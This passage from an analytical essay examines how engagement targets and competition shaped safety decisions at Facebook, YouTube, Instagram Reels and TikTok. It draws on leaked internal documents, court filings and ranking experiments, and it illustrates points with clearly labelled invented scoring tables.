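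*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel, Roth, Ryu and Shi, 2025) is more optimistic. It considers a person who consults several AI advisers, each with aims that differ from the person's own. Under certain conditions, competition between the advisers lets the person do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser. The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the advisers' aims is close to the person's aims, so that their biases can offset one another, as when someone compares a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper. Feeds that depend on advertising mostly share a bias towards keeping people watching for longer, so adding another such feed does not offset it.

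## Changing what the ranking rewards

A company can change which kinds of posts its feed favours by changing what the ranking counts, without altering any safety rule. In the invented example of three posts, doubling the weight on comments put an abusive rant back at the top of the feed, even though the platform was still demoting it. Facebook made a change of this kind in January 2018, and leaked documents record the new weights and what the company's researchers thought of the results.

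The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories from them in September 2021. Haugen also disclosed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress. 17 news organisations then obtained the redacted copies. That October, Haugen testified to Congress and the British Parliament. Most of what the public knows about the files comes from the passages reporters chose to quote.

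### The points system

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook's data scientists suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends, but they never established the cause of the decline.

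Zuckerberg gave the public a different reason. He said watching video passively was worse for people's well-being than talking to friends and family, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. From then on, product managers were to aim for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). An employee in an internal training video gave both reasons, saying that the company had an ethical duty to users and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

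The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how the team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they valued. The team also drew on experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of response kept people posting. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the team did not appear to have asked people about the content of posts or comments.

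A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, as was a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Metz puts a reply to an event invitation at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz put it at 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting merely belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

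The table applies these weights to two invented posts. Only close friends respond to the photo, and the calculation assumes a multiplier of 1 for them.

| | Points each | Wedding photo | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 150 likes, 150 points | 30 likes, 30 points |
| Reactions | 5 | 30 "love", 150 points | 40 "angry", 200 points |
| Reshares without text | 5 | none | 10 reshares, 50 points |
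| Significant comments | 30 | 6 comments, 180 points | 40 comments, 1,200 points |
| **Total among close friends** | | **480** | **1,480** |
| Total among members of a group | | | 740 |
| Total among strangers | | | 444 |

More people responded to the photo, but the attack scores three times as much if the people arguing are friends. It still scores well above the photo if they are members of a group, and just below it if they are all strangers. A comment could count as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols, so a five-word insult scored as much as five words of congratulation.

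These points measured interactions that had already happened, whereas the ranking system worked from predictions of them.

### What Facebook's researchers found

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. It slowed the decline in comments and raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz reported that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a November 2019 research note that Metz quoted credited MSI with increasing the time people spent looking at their feeds. Users also saw more from close friends, which they found more meaningful.

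But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while posts about self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed post mocking white people had received 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares. If all the comments were significant and none of the shares included text, it earned 545,000 points before any multiplier, the same as 545,000 likes. Peretti had a business interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher checked BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites, and found that links with more negative comments got more clicks.

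Political parties complained too. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Party staff might find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own campaigning, but they were admitting to conduct that made them look bad, and the incentive they described matches the one in the table. A measured 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages is weaker evidence because it followed clashes over Catalan independence.

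When publishers adapt like this, more harmful posts can get through even if a protection works exactly as before. In the earlier threshold example, a classifier set at 0.70 missed 2,000 of 10,000 harmful posts. If publishers respond to a new formula by producing twice as many such posts, the classifier will miss 4,000 at the same threshold.

Demotions could also fail when a post's score was high enough. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad, but half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Nobody has shown how many users saw such posts, or how much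 of the problem came from the 2018 weights. Other boosts contributed, including one that could give live video a weight as high as 600.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

The angry reaction tested how readily Facebook would revise its formula. Starting in 2017, the company counted every reaction emoji as five likes, though it told the news site Mashable that they counted for only "a little more". It cut the figure to four in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. An outside report from the same year, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the MSI change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

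In April 2019, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though it is unclear how widely the company used it. By July, staff were circulating a proposal to cut the ranking weight of "angry", "wow" and "haha" reactions to that of a like or less. Managers dropped it at the last minute. A staff member later explained that they had been cautious because the company did not want to distinguish between its users' emotions. Somebody raised the idea again later that year, and Facebook again did not change the weights.

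In 2020, further research found that people disliked receiving angry reactions. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at 2. Metz quoted a planning document showing that staff had consulted the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Managers had put off the fix for more than a year. After it was made, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they found no change in users' activity.

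The volume of clicks helps explain this. In 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned about 3% as many points as likes did. They made little difference to most posts, but were concentrated on the ones that worried the integrity team.

But the cut would have changed very little for the invented pair of posts. If comments stayed at 30 points, the attack would still score 1,280 among friends, while the photo would fall to 390. Most of the attack's points come from comments, and the larger dispute inside Facebook was about comments and reshares.

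Integrity staff had noticed that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system expected people to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, lowering this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She wrote in a memo about the meeting that he was open to testing this, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

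Facebook adopted MSI as a measure of what was good for people, and two years later its chief executive cited it as a reason to refuse a protection. A new objective can weaken safety long after launch, because the company has to judge every later safeguard by its effect on the number it has promised to raise.

Facebook could revise the formula faster when users were leaving. In April 2018, it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it used a different mix with more video. This took about five months, whereas the angry reaction kept its extra weight for 14 months after the July 2019 proposal. The two changes may not have been equally difficult, but staff had described the emoji fix as easy.

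Facebook publicly denied that ranking was to blame for political division. Stone, the company's spokesman, said that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades, since long before Facebook existed. This is true, but the researchers had claimed only that the formula rewarded hostile posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had an integrity team for that reason. A spokeswoman said that MSI was no "sea change", because Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less influence over the ranking of political posts.

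Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Merrill and Oremus had made the emoji weights sound more sinister than they were, since engineers had a new signal and had to give it some weight. That is a fair defence of first choosing five points, but a weaker defence of keeping the extra weight after the 2019 findings.

### Did Facebook have a rival in mind?

The Facebook case partly meets the first condition of the attribution test. Facebook did not repeal a rule in January 2018, but Zuckerberg later declined to extend a safeguard that had worked in early tests. The case also meets the third condition, although the best measurements come from the fixes rather than the original change.

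It does not meet the second. Facebook was responding to falling engagement, and nobody names a competitor in the passages that Hagey and Horwitz, Metz, and Merrill and Oremus quoted. The employee in the training video worried about people leaving but did not mention where they might go. A memo that names a rival may still exist, since Gizmodo's index of the files lists many more internal notes about the metric. The rival is unlikely to be TikTok, because the News Feed team adopted the goal in November 2017, before the app arrived in the United States. YouTube is more plausible, but Facebook was trying to show people less professional video, which would be an odd way to compete with a video site.

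### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube had changed its own objective in 2012. Until then, its search results and recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, which encouraged misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session. In a post for video makers, YouTube argued that people who watched more were happier with what they found, and that longer viewing would bring in more revenue. The switch dealt with a real problem, and users were probably glad to see less clickbait.

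In the autumn of that year, the chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a target of one billion hours watched per day by the end of 2016, about ten times the existing figure. According to The Information, managers told employees that the target mattered more than any other measure, including revenue. The book-summary site Shortform attributes the target to another YouTube leader, Shishir Mehrotra, and says the number was largely arbitrary, chosen because it was simple and inspiring. YouTube reached it in October 2016, under Kamangar's successor, Susan Wojcicki.

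YouTube's executives saw television as their competitor. In a post to video makers, YouTube pointed out that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and managers presented the target of a billion hours a day as roughly a fifth of the world's television viewing. Online rivals came up later. In July 2015, Griffith (2015) described Facebook as a formidable challenger, with four billion video views a day, but reported that Wojcicki was not worried. In Business Insider's *YouTube leader disses Facebook video*, Wojcicki argued that videos that played automatically inflated Facebook's figure, and that watch time was the better measure. By January 2016, according to Social Media Today, Facebook users were watching about 100 million hours of video a day, a tenth of YouTube's target.

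The YouTube case has evidence of a rival from the time of the decision, which the Facebook case lacks. But that rival was television, a much larger and older competitor, and YouTube was trying to take viewing time from it. Television was not gaining on YouTube, so the target looks more like ambition than a response to pressure.

YouTube staff warned that its recommendation system was promoting harmful videos. The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg investigation, drew on conversations with more than 20 current and recent employees. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, which owns YouTube, suggested keeping videos that nearly broke the rules on the site but no longer recommending them. The head of YouTube policy received the proposal before Zunger left in 2016, and the company turned it down. In February 2018, a video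 claiming that victims of the Parkland school shooting were actors reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff proposed limiting recommendations there to vetted news sources, and management refused. The person who described the refusal did not know the reason for it, but said that YouTube was then trying to increase viewing of news videos.

The journalist Mark Bergen, who wrote a history of YouTube, described similar refusals in Fresh Air's *How YouTube became one of the planet's most influential media businesses* (2022). Matthew Mengerink, who joined Google in 2015, was among several people who raised concerns about recommendations. They were told that choosing what to recommend might weaken YouTube's legal protection from liability for its users' videos, and that the audience, not staff in California, should decide what was popular. Neither objection involved a competitor. Bloomberg's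 sources said that leaders were afraid of reducing engagement, and one former manager recalled being too busy trying to hit the targets to notice much else.

In late 2016, when some video makers were threatening to move to other sites, YouTube began planning Project Bean, which would have paid them according to how many people watched their videos and for how long. The plan could have rewarded outrage directly, and one person involved thought it might have made the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones one of the highest-paid people on the site. Engineers worked on it for at least a year, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it in October 2017. Two people familiar with the exchange said he was partly concerned that it would worsen "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already believe, while a third said the payments were too complex. If the first account is right,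 this is one of the few documented occasions when competition pushed a platform towards a riskier design and an executive refused.

YouTube disputes that it put engagement above everything else. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that extreme content generally performs poorly, that the company had added a measure of "social responsibility" to its recommendations in late 2016, and that it had updated its policies more than 30 times in 2018 alone. Fortune (2019) reported that the company judged viewers' satisfaction partly from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube introduced these measures around the time it reached its target, so they are little evidence of its priorities during the four years it spent pursuing that target. In 2019, it also adopted a policy close to the one Zunger had proposed.

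Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, defended the target in court in February 2026, during a trial over harm to young users. He testified that the site "is not designed to maximize time" and that the company would regard endless scrolling as a failure, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). His testimony is hard to reconcile with a company-wide goal measured in hours, unless one assumes, as YouTube did in 2012, that time is a good measure of value. Shortform notes, though, that the company gave up some watch time along the way.

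On the attribution test, YouTube withheld a protection when it rejected Zunger's proposal, but the reasons people gave were legal caution, deference to viewers and fear of losing engagement. These accounts also don't measure how much harmful viewing the target caused. Bloomberg cited an estimate that fewer than 20 channels spreading vaccine falsehoods had reached more than 170 million viewers, but didn't compare that with their reach under the older ranking.

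### What experiments on ranking have found

Several researchers have tried to isolate the effect of ranking systems, which leaked memos and interviews cannot fully separate from what people would have watched anyway. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* summarises work from Cornell and Berkeley that found X's algorithm amplified emotional posts, especially angry ones. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that combining personalised rankings with rewards for engagement led people to consume more ideologically extreme material and left the audience more polarised.

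The largest recent field test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election. A control group of 2,729 kept each platform's normal ranking, and the rest received one of five alternatives. Two ranked posts higher for qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third inserted news from credible outlets. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts that a language model judged appealing to both parties and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

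The researchers measured affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Averaged over the five alternatives, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny. This included a drop of about 1.5 degrees, on a 100-point scale, in the gap in warmth towards the two parties. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the drop is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of growth. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

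People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which holds for X but not for Facebook. A Facebook manager with an engagement target could still object to the change because of the lost time, much as Zuckerberg objected because of MSI.

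The sample has limits. The extension worked only on desktop computers, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and responses fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 in the final survey. Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded two of the five alternatives. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier ten-day experiment on X, in which Piccardi and colleagues moved polarising posts down the feed and found a similar drop of 2.1 degrees.

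In experiments run with Meta's cooperation, removing reshares from people's feeds for a few months, or putting posts in chronological order, did not change polarisation, although it did affect which political posts people saw. Facebook's integrity staff may therefore still have been right that reshares carried a disproportionate amount of misinformation.

None of these experiments could test the complaint from Poland. A political party rewrites its posts when a formula applies to its whole audience, but has no reason to for a few thousand people with a browser extension. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation further if a platform adopted them, partly because publishers would adapt. By the same reasoning, an experiment that changes only what a sample of users sees will miss much of the harm done when a platform starts to reward arguments.

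## Launching a copy of a rival's product before its protections

Instagram launched Reels, a feed of 15-second videos with music and visual effects, in the United States and nearly 50 other countries on 5 August 2020. *Everything to know about Instagram Reels, Facebook’s new TikTok rival* (Abril, 2020) called it a copycat. It is clear without internal documents that the company was competing with TikTok, so Reels is a better test of the effects of competition than Facebook's 2018 ranking formula or YouTube's billion-hour target. The dispute is over whether Meta also launched Reels before its protections were ready.

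Instagram had been testing Reels for months before the launch, in Brazil since the previous November and in France, Germany and India since earlier that summer, according to NDTV. It had also copied a rival before, with disappearing Stories that resembled Snapchat's. But Meta had good reason to hurry that August. President Trump was threatening to shut TikTok down in the United States, and TikTok was looking for a buyer for its American business. TikTok's users would need a replacement if it closed. Otherwise, it would keep drawing people's time away from Instagram.

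### Why strangers' videos need different protections

People with public accounts could share their reels to a new space in Explore, Instagram's page of recommended posts, where anyone could see them. Reels from private accounts went only to followers, according to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Reels*.

People who choose whom to follow do some of the filtering themselves, and many of those who comment on a post already know or like its author. When a feed shows strangers' videos, eligibility rules and classifiers have to do all the filtering.

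They also have to do it much better than before. Suppose a classifier misses one in five harmful videos, and each missed video reaches 200 followers. Harmful uploads then get 40 views each on average. If the feed instead shows each missed video to 20,000 strangers, the average rises to 4,000, and the classifier would have to miss only one in 500 to bring it back down to 40. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could apply the same protections to a new feed and still expose people to a hundred times as much harmful video.

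Recommendations also bring strangers to the person who made the video, and Meta had evidence of this danger more than a year before the launch. In New Mexico's case against Meta over harm to young users, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites internal tests from June 2019. Instagram recommended similar accounts to users who followed minors, and showed them photos of teenagers in Explore. Teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to users it classed as groomers. Reels then gave teenagers with public accounts another way to appear in Explore.

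In October 2020, a Meta employee blamed the People You May Know feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules, so Reels may not have become the main route for predators.

### What the comment study measured

The best-known evidence about Reels comes from Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta who tested ways of ranking feeds. He gave internal documents to the BBC, whose March 2026 report was republished by MyJoyOnline. One document showed that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels posts than in comments on posts in the main Instagram feed. Hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7% more. Motyl said Meta had launched Reels without sufficient safeguards.

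The BBC gave these differences without the underlying rates. If one comment in 1,000 on the main feed was bullying, the rate on Reels would be 1.75 in 1,000. That is a lot of comments on a platform of Instagram's size, but it would not be obvious to most users. It's also hard to tell whether a 7% difference is more than chance without knowing how many comments the researchers examined.

The study is good evidence that Reels had a more hostile comment section, but much weaker evidence that missing safeguards were the cause. The two feeds had different audiences and different posts, and either difference could produce a large gap in hostility. In the invented example below, strangers are three times as likely as followers to write a bullying comment, and moderation works equally well in both places.

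| | Main feed | Reels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments from strangers | 10% | 55% |
| Bullying per 1,000 comments from strangers | 3 | 3 |
| Bullying per 1,000 comments from followers | 1 | 1 |
| **Bullying per 1,000 comments overall** | **1.2** | **2.1** |

The overall rate is 75% higher on Reels, the same gap as in Meta's study, only because more of the comments come from strangers. If this explained the real gap, copying every existing protection from the main feed to Reels would not have narrowed it. That wouldn't excuse Meta, which chose to bring in the strangers and could have added stronger filters to compensate.

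The three percentages also differ widely. If Reels had launched with no comment moderation, hate speech and incitement would probably have been far more common there too. Perhaps Meta's existing tools worked reasonably well on Reels against those but badly against bullying, which depends more on who is speaking to whom. Instagram already had trouble with bullying. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), a campaign group's list of court exhibits, quotes an internal study from October 2018 which found that classifiers and policies "do not address many of these conflicts" between users. Teenagers were tormenting one another, often without breaking any rule. The comment study counted only comments that broke the rules, so it would have missed such behaviour on both feeds when it broke none.

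Meta could have settled the question with a holdout experiment, by withholding a comment filter from a random group of Reels users or by showing the same reels to followers and to strangers. It had the means to do so. Motyl told the BBC that his experiments sometimes involved hundreds of millions of people, many of whom did not know they were taking part.

### Who got the staff, and who could say no

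Former employees gave the BBC two explanations for the state of Reels. One was staffing. Facebook bought Brandon Silverman's social media monitoring tool, CrowdTangle, in 2016, and he took part in some senior discussions in this period. He remembered safety teams struggling to get approval for a few hires while another team mentioned that it had "just got 700 for Instagram Reels". The company had refused requests for two child protection specialists and for ten people to work on election integrity.

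Twelve people is less than 2% of 700. The comparison leaves out how many people already worked on safety, and a new product needs engineers. Meta told CBS News that 40,000 people work on safety and security there, a category that the FTC considers much broader than integrity work. Still, a company that could afford 700 people for Reels could afford twelve more, so if Silverman's memory is right, the refusals reflected what managers thought was worth hiring for. Silverman described Zuckerberg as "very paranoid" about competition and willing to spend any amount to meet it.

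His account doesn't show that Meta moved people from safety to Reels. The safety teams may have kept all their staff and still fallen behind, because Reels gave them a new feed to look after.

The other explanation, from Motyl, was that safety staff needed the agreement of the teams in charge of Reels before they could introduce a protection there. He said those teams had "incentives to not let those products launch" because toxic posts got more engagement, and he called this a power imbalance.

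A veto of this kind can block a protection that would benefit the company as a whole. In the earlier cost model, a protection on a feed with no close rival cost $40 million in lost viewing and saved $75 million, of which only $20 million came from keeping users who would otherwise have left. A product team responsible only for use of its feed would count the $40 million cost but only that $20 million of the savings. It would therefore refuse the protection even with no close rival, although the company would gain $35 million overall. A close rival would give the team more reason to refuse.

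Giving the product team some power to object is reasonable, since they are best placed to notice when a badly made filter deletes harmless comments or breaks a feature. But they shouldn't also decide whether the harm is worth preventing. Meta could have let the safety team launch a protection unless somebody outside both teams overruled it, so that the Reels team had to make the case against the protection.

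Court testimony gives some support to the former employees' accounts in the BBC's report. In February 2026, the computer scientist Damon McCoy testified in the New Mexico trial that, according to internal documents, Meta had released Reels and its chatbots without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). McCoy was interpreting the documents and had not taken part in the launch.

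In July 2020, a month before Reels launched in America, a Meta employee asked in an internal chat what the company was doing about child grooming, having heard that it was happening a lot on TikTok. A colleague replied, "Somewhere between zero and negligible. Child safety is an explicit non-goal this half". Fortune (2024) took the exchange from New Mexico's lawsuit. TikTok comes up only as a place where grooming was common, and if anything the question suggests that a rival's problems had made somebody at Meta worry about its own. The quoted lines contain no mention of Reels and no reason why child safety was not a goal. Meta replied that the complaint relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents".

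Meta also rejected the accounts in the BBC's report. A spokesperson said, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." The company pointed to its strict policies, its investment in safety over the previous decade and the protections it has since built into teenagers' accounts. The quoted statement denies intent but doesn't address the twelve refused hires, the Reels team's veto or the comment study, which could all be true even if Meta never set out to amplify harmful content.

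Reels comes closer to passing the attribution test than the Facebook and YouTube cases. The launch was a response to a rival, and Motyl's documents include a measurement of harm. Motyl also said the approach to Reels was to move as quickly as possible whatever the effect on users. But neither he nor McCoy is quoted naming a finished protection that Meta left out because of TikTok, and the measurement compares two different feeds, not the same feed with and without a safeguard. An engineer's claim that Meta allowed more borderline content to catch up with TikTok is more explicit about the motive, but it concerns demotions, not the launch.

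### Violent videos on Reels

Instagram later put recommendations in its main feed too, so people who opened the app to see their friends now also depended on the eligibility rules. An internal presentation reported "significant increases in consumption and time spent" in early tests, according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

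On 26 February 2025, those rules failed, and users around the world opened Reels to find one video after another of people being injured or killed. A school counsellor in Utah heard fourth graders joking about what they had seen. Meta apologised and said it had "fixed an error" that had caused Reels to recommend videos it should not have.

An error could plausibly explain such a sudden change. The surge came less than two months after Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require more confidence before removing posts, but no evidence connects the two. No one has linked the error to TikTok either, so the incident fails the second part of the attribution test.

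The error can explain why the videos spread that day, but not why Instagram had so many of them. Between February and April, CBS News found more than 600 accounts that packaged real violence as short meme videos. Matthew Furman, a 22-year-old student in Arizona, ran more than 40 such pages from 12 phones and had over 10 million followers. On 26 February he noticed his old posts going viral, and he estimated that he gained 200,000 followers in a day. The posts had been on Instagram for months, and they hadn't reached a wider audience only because the recommendation system happened not to be promoting them.

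Furman also ran pages about Bible quotes and orange cats, but the violent ones did best. Owners of violent pages sold promotions to gambling sites, cryptocurrency apps and pornography businesses that couldn't advertise openly on Instagram. Furman claimed to have made $250,000 this way in a year, and CBS News saw records for about $60,000 of it. An internal study that Motyl gave the BBC had warned that Facebook's algorithm let creators earn the most by posting things that were bad for the people watching, and the owners of these pages were making money that way on Reels.

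Meta's policy is not to recommend violent posts, and the company covers many of them with a warning screen that users can click through. But CBS News found more than 300 accounts that Instagram was suggesting to users even after flagging some of the accounts' posts as sensitive. Instagram was also inconsistent within a single account, putting a warning on a clip of a pedestrian being hit by a car but not on a clip, posted the same day, of somebody being thrown from a car in a crash.

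If Meta had been matching a competitor's lower standards, TikTok would probably show at least as much violence. CBS News tested this by searching both apps for the same 30-plus keywords.

| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant accounts found | 116 | 40 |
| Combined followers | 4.4 million | 132,000 |
| Views on recent videos | more than 75 million | about 6 million |

The test measured what people could find by searching, which may differ from what the feeds recommend, and people posting on TikTok may use code words to avoid detection. But TikTok's written policies are also stricter. TikTok deletes a video of a fatal shooting, while Instagram may leave it up behind a warning. Several people who ran violent pages said TikTok was stricter, and one complained that it had instantly removed one of his posts.

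Instagram copied TikTok's format but was more permissive about which videos it showed. Competition may have contributed to this, because a company that is behind has more to gain from videos that hold people's attention. But Meta could not say that it had to allow gore to match TikTok.

Researchers who posed as teenagers on Instagram found that Reels was among the features that recommended adult strangers to their test accounts, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Meta has tried to limit contact between adult strangers and underage users, but the researchers found that adults could still reach those users through many other features.

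Meta has tried to reduce unwelcome recommendations. Mosseri acknowledged in testimony that recommendations can go wrong, as when a woman saw posts about babies after a miscarriage, and pointed to a "recommendations reset" that lets people start again (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, Meta described a new model for Facebook's version of Reels that learns from surveys asking how well a video matches the viewer's interests (PPC Land, 2026), and said the model had also improved retention. Both measures treat a bad recommendation as a mismatch with the viewer's tastes. A reset comes after the person has seen the video, and a viewer who enjoys car crash videos would rate them highly in the survey.

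### The view from TikTok

TikTok, the leader in short video, was also hurrying. Ruofan Ding, a machine-learning engineer who worked on its recommendation system from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that the company tried to improve its algorithm almost every week to gain market share. Over that time he began to see more borderline content and other problematic posts, which appeared only after a user had been browsing for a while.

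Ding's team paid little attention to what was in the videos. "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number," he said. He compared his colleagues to engineers who build a car's engine and trust another team to make the brakes. The comparison makes TikTok look less safe, because carmakers don't replace the engine every week after the brakes have passed their tests. A safety team that checks one version of a ranking system learns a limited amount about the next one. And if the worst posts turn up late in a session, a tester who watches only the first twenty videos will miss them.

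His account includes no figures and describes what he noticed while the platform, its users and his own awareness of the problem were all changing. It does suggest that a company can feel pressure from rivals even when it isn't losing. By then TikTok was competing with Reels and Shorts, which had been built to resemble it.

Internal documents that emerged in American lawsuits reveal more of what TikTok knew. A heavily redacted strategy paper from September 2021, quoted by the Tech Oversight Project, described compulsive use of the app as "rampant" and called for better tools to help people manage their time. It noted that younger users are especially sensitive to social rewards and have little ability to regulate themselves. According to a court filing reported by Carrier Management (2023), internal documents also showed that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, knew young people were more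 likely to copy the dangerous stunts they saw on the app.

The strategy paper cited internal research that users' "biggest usage deterrent is that they think the platform is addictive". Users had noticed a harm and were cutting back because of it, and TikTok's staff were using this as a business argument for a protection. This fits the third column of the cost model, where a protection recovers its cost because people can see the problem. But the deterrent was users' belief that the app was addictive, so TikTok could have kept them either by making it less addictive or by persuading them that it wasn't.

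TikTok called the whistleblowers' accounts in the BBC's report "fabricated claims". It said it invests in technology that stops harmful posts before anyone views them, and that teenagers' accounts have more than 50 safety features and settings switched on by default. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict Ding's point that the ranking kept changing.

In 2025 a member of TikTok's trust and safety team, whom the BBC called Nick, showed reporters an internal dashboard that ranked a complaint about a politician who had been compared to a chicken above one from a 16-year-old in Iraq, who said somebody was sharing sexualised images presented as being of her. Nick thought the company wanted to stay on good terms with governments that might regulate or ban it. TikTok replied that dedicated teams handle child safety cases in parallel, so a low ranking in one queue doesn't mean neglect. If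 Nick is right, fear of governments can distort a company's priorities much as fear of rivals can.

### YouTube Shorts

YouTube released Shorts, its own feed of short vertical videos, in the United States in 2021. According to the school districts' brief, TikTok staff had already described a "short-video war" in an internal document from 2020 and noted that people could swipe through Shorts just as they did on TikTok.

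The record of which protections were missing is clearer for YouTube Shorts than for Reels. In 2020 YouTube introduced bedtime reminders, which prompt people to stop watching at a time they have chosen. In 2021 it began switching them on automatically for users who gave their age as 13 to 17. But the reminders did not work on Shorts, which YouTube was using to attract teenagers, until 2022.

A second protection took longer. In 2021, YouTube consulted experts on how its recommendations might affect teenagers' mental health. The experts were concerned about videos that are harmless one at a time but harmful in bulk, such as those that invite viewers to compare their bodies with other people's. They thought three or more such videos in a session was too many, but someone who watched one with a lot of comparison had a 45% chance of being recommended two more in the Watch Next panel. YouTube's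 staff designed a classifier to recognise these videos and spread them out, and presented the project, called VIBE, in August 2022.

At first VIBE covered only Watch Next. It reached Shorts in the last quarter of 2023, more than two years after Shorts launched in the United States. Even then, it applied only to signed-in users who had told YouTube they were teenagers, about 3% of daily users. VIBE was probably needed more on Shorts than on Watch Next, because people can swipe through many similar short videos in a few minutes.

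No one seems to have measured the effects of the delay. Jessica DiVento Dzuban, then YouTube's global head of mental health, thought it would probably be unethical to withhold VIBE from some users as an experiment, because the company expected them to be at greater risk without it. This is a serious objection to testing safety features this way. But while VIBE covered Watch Next and not Shorts, YouTube was already withholding it from everyone who used Shorts, apparently without studying the effects.

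The brief gives one piece of evidence about YouTube's motives, a 2019 strategy document that identified late-night, unintentional and habitual heavy use as problems that particularly affected young people. It also expressed concern that Meta's revenue was growing faster than YouTube's, and proposed feeds that would encourage "more scrolling" and a video format designed for phones. Competition therefore helps to explain why YouTube wanted something like Shorts, but not why the protections were late. They might have been late because engineers had to rebuild them for a different kind of feed.

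Lawyers wrote the brief to get their case to trial, so it naturally leaves out whatever YouTube did well. Google said that the lawsuits "fundamentally misunderstand" how YouTube works and that the allegations were "simply not true", according to Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms*. Google also pointed to the safety controls it had developed with experts. But the dates of the bedtime reminders and of VIBE are specific enough to check against YouTube's own records, and a general denial does little to dispute them.

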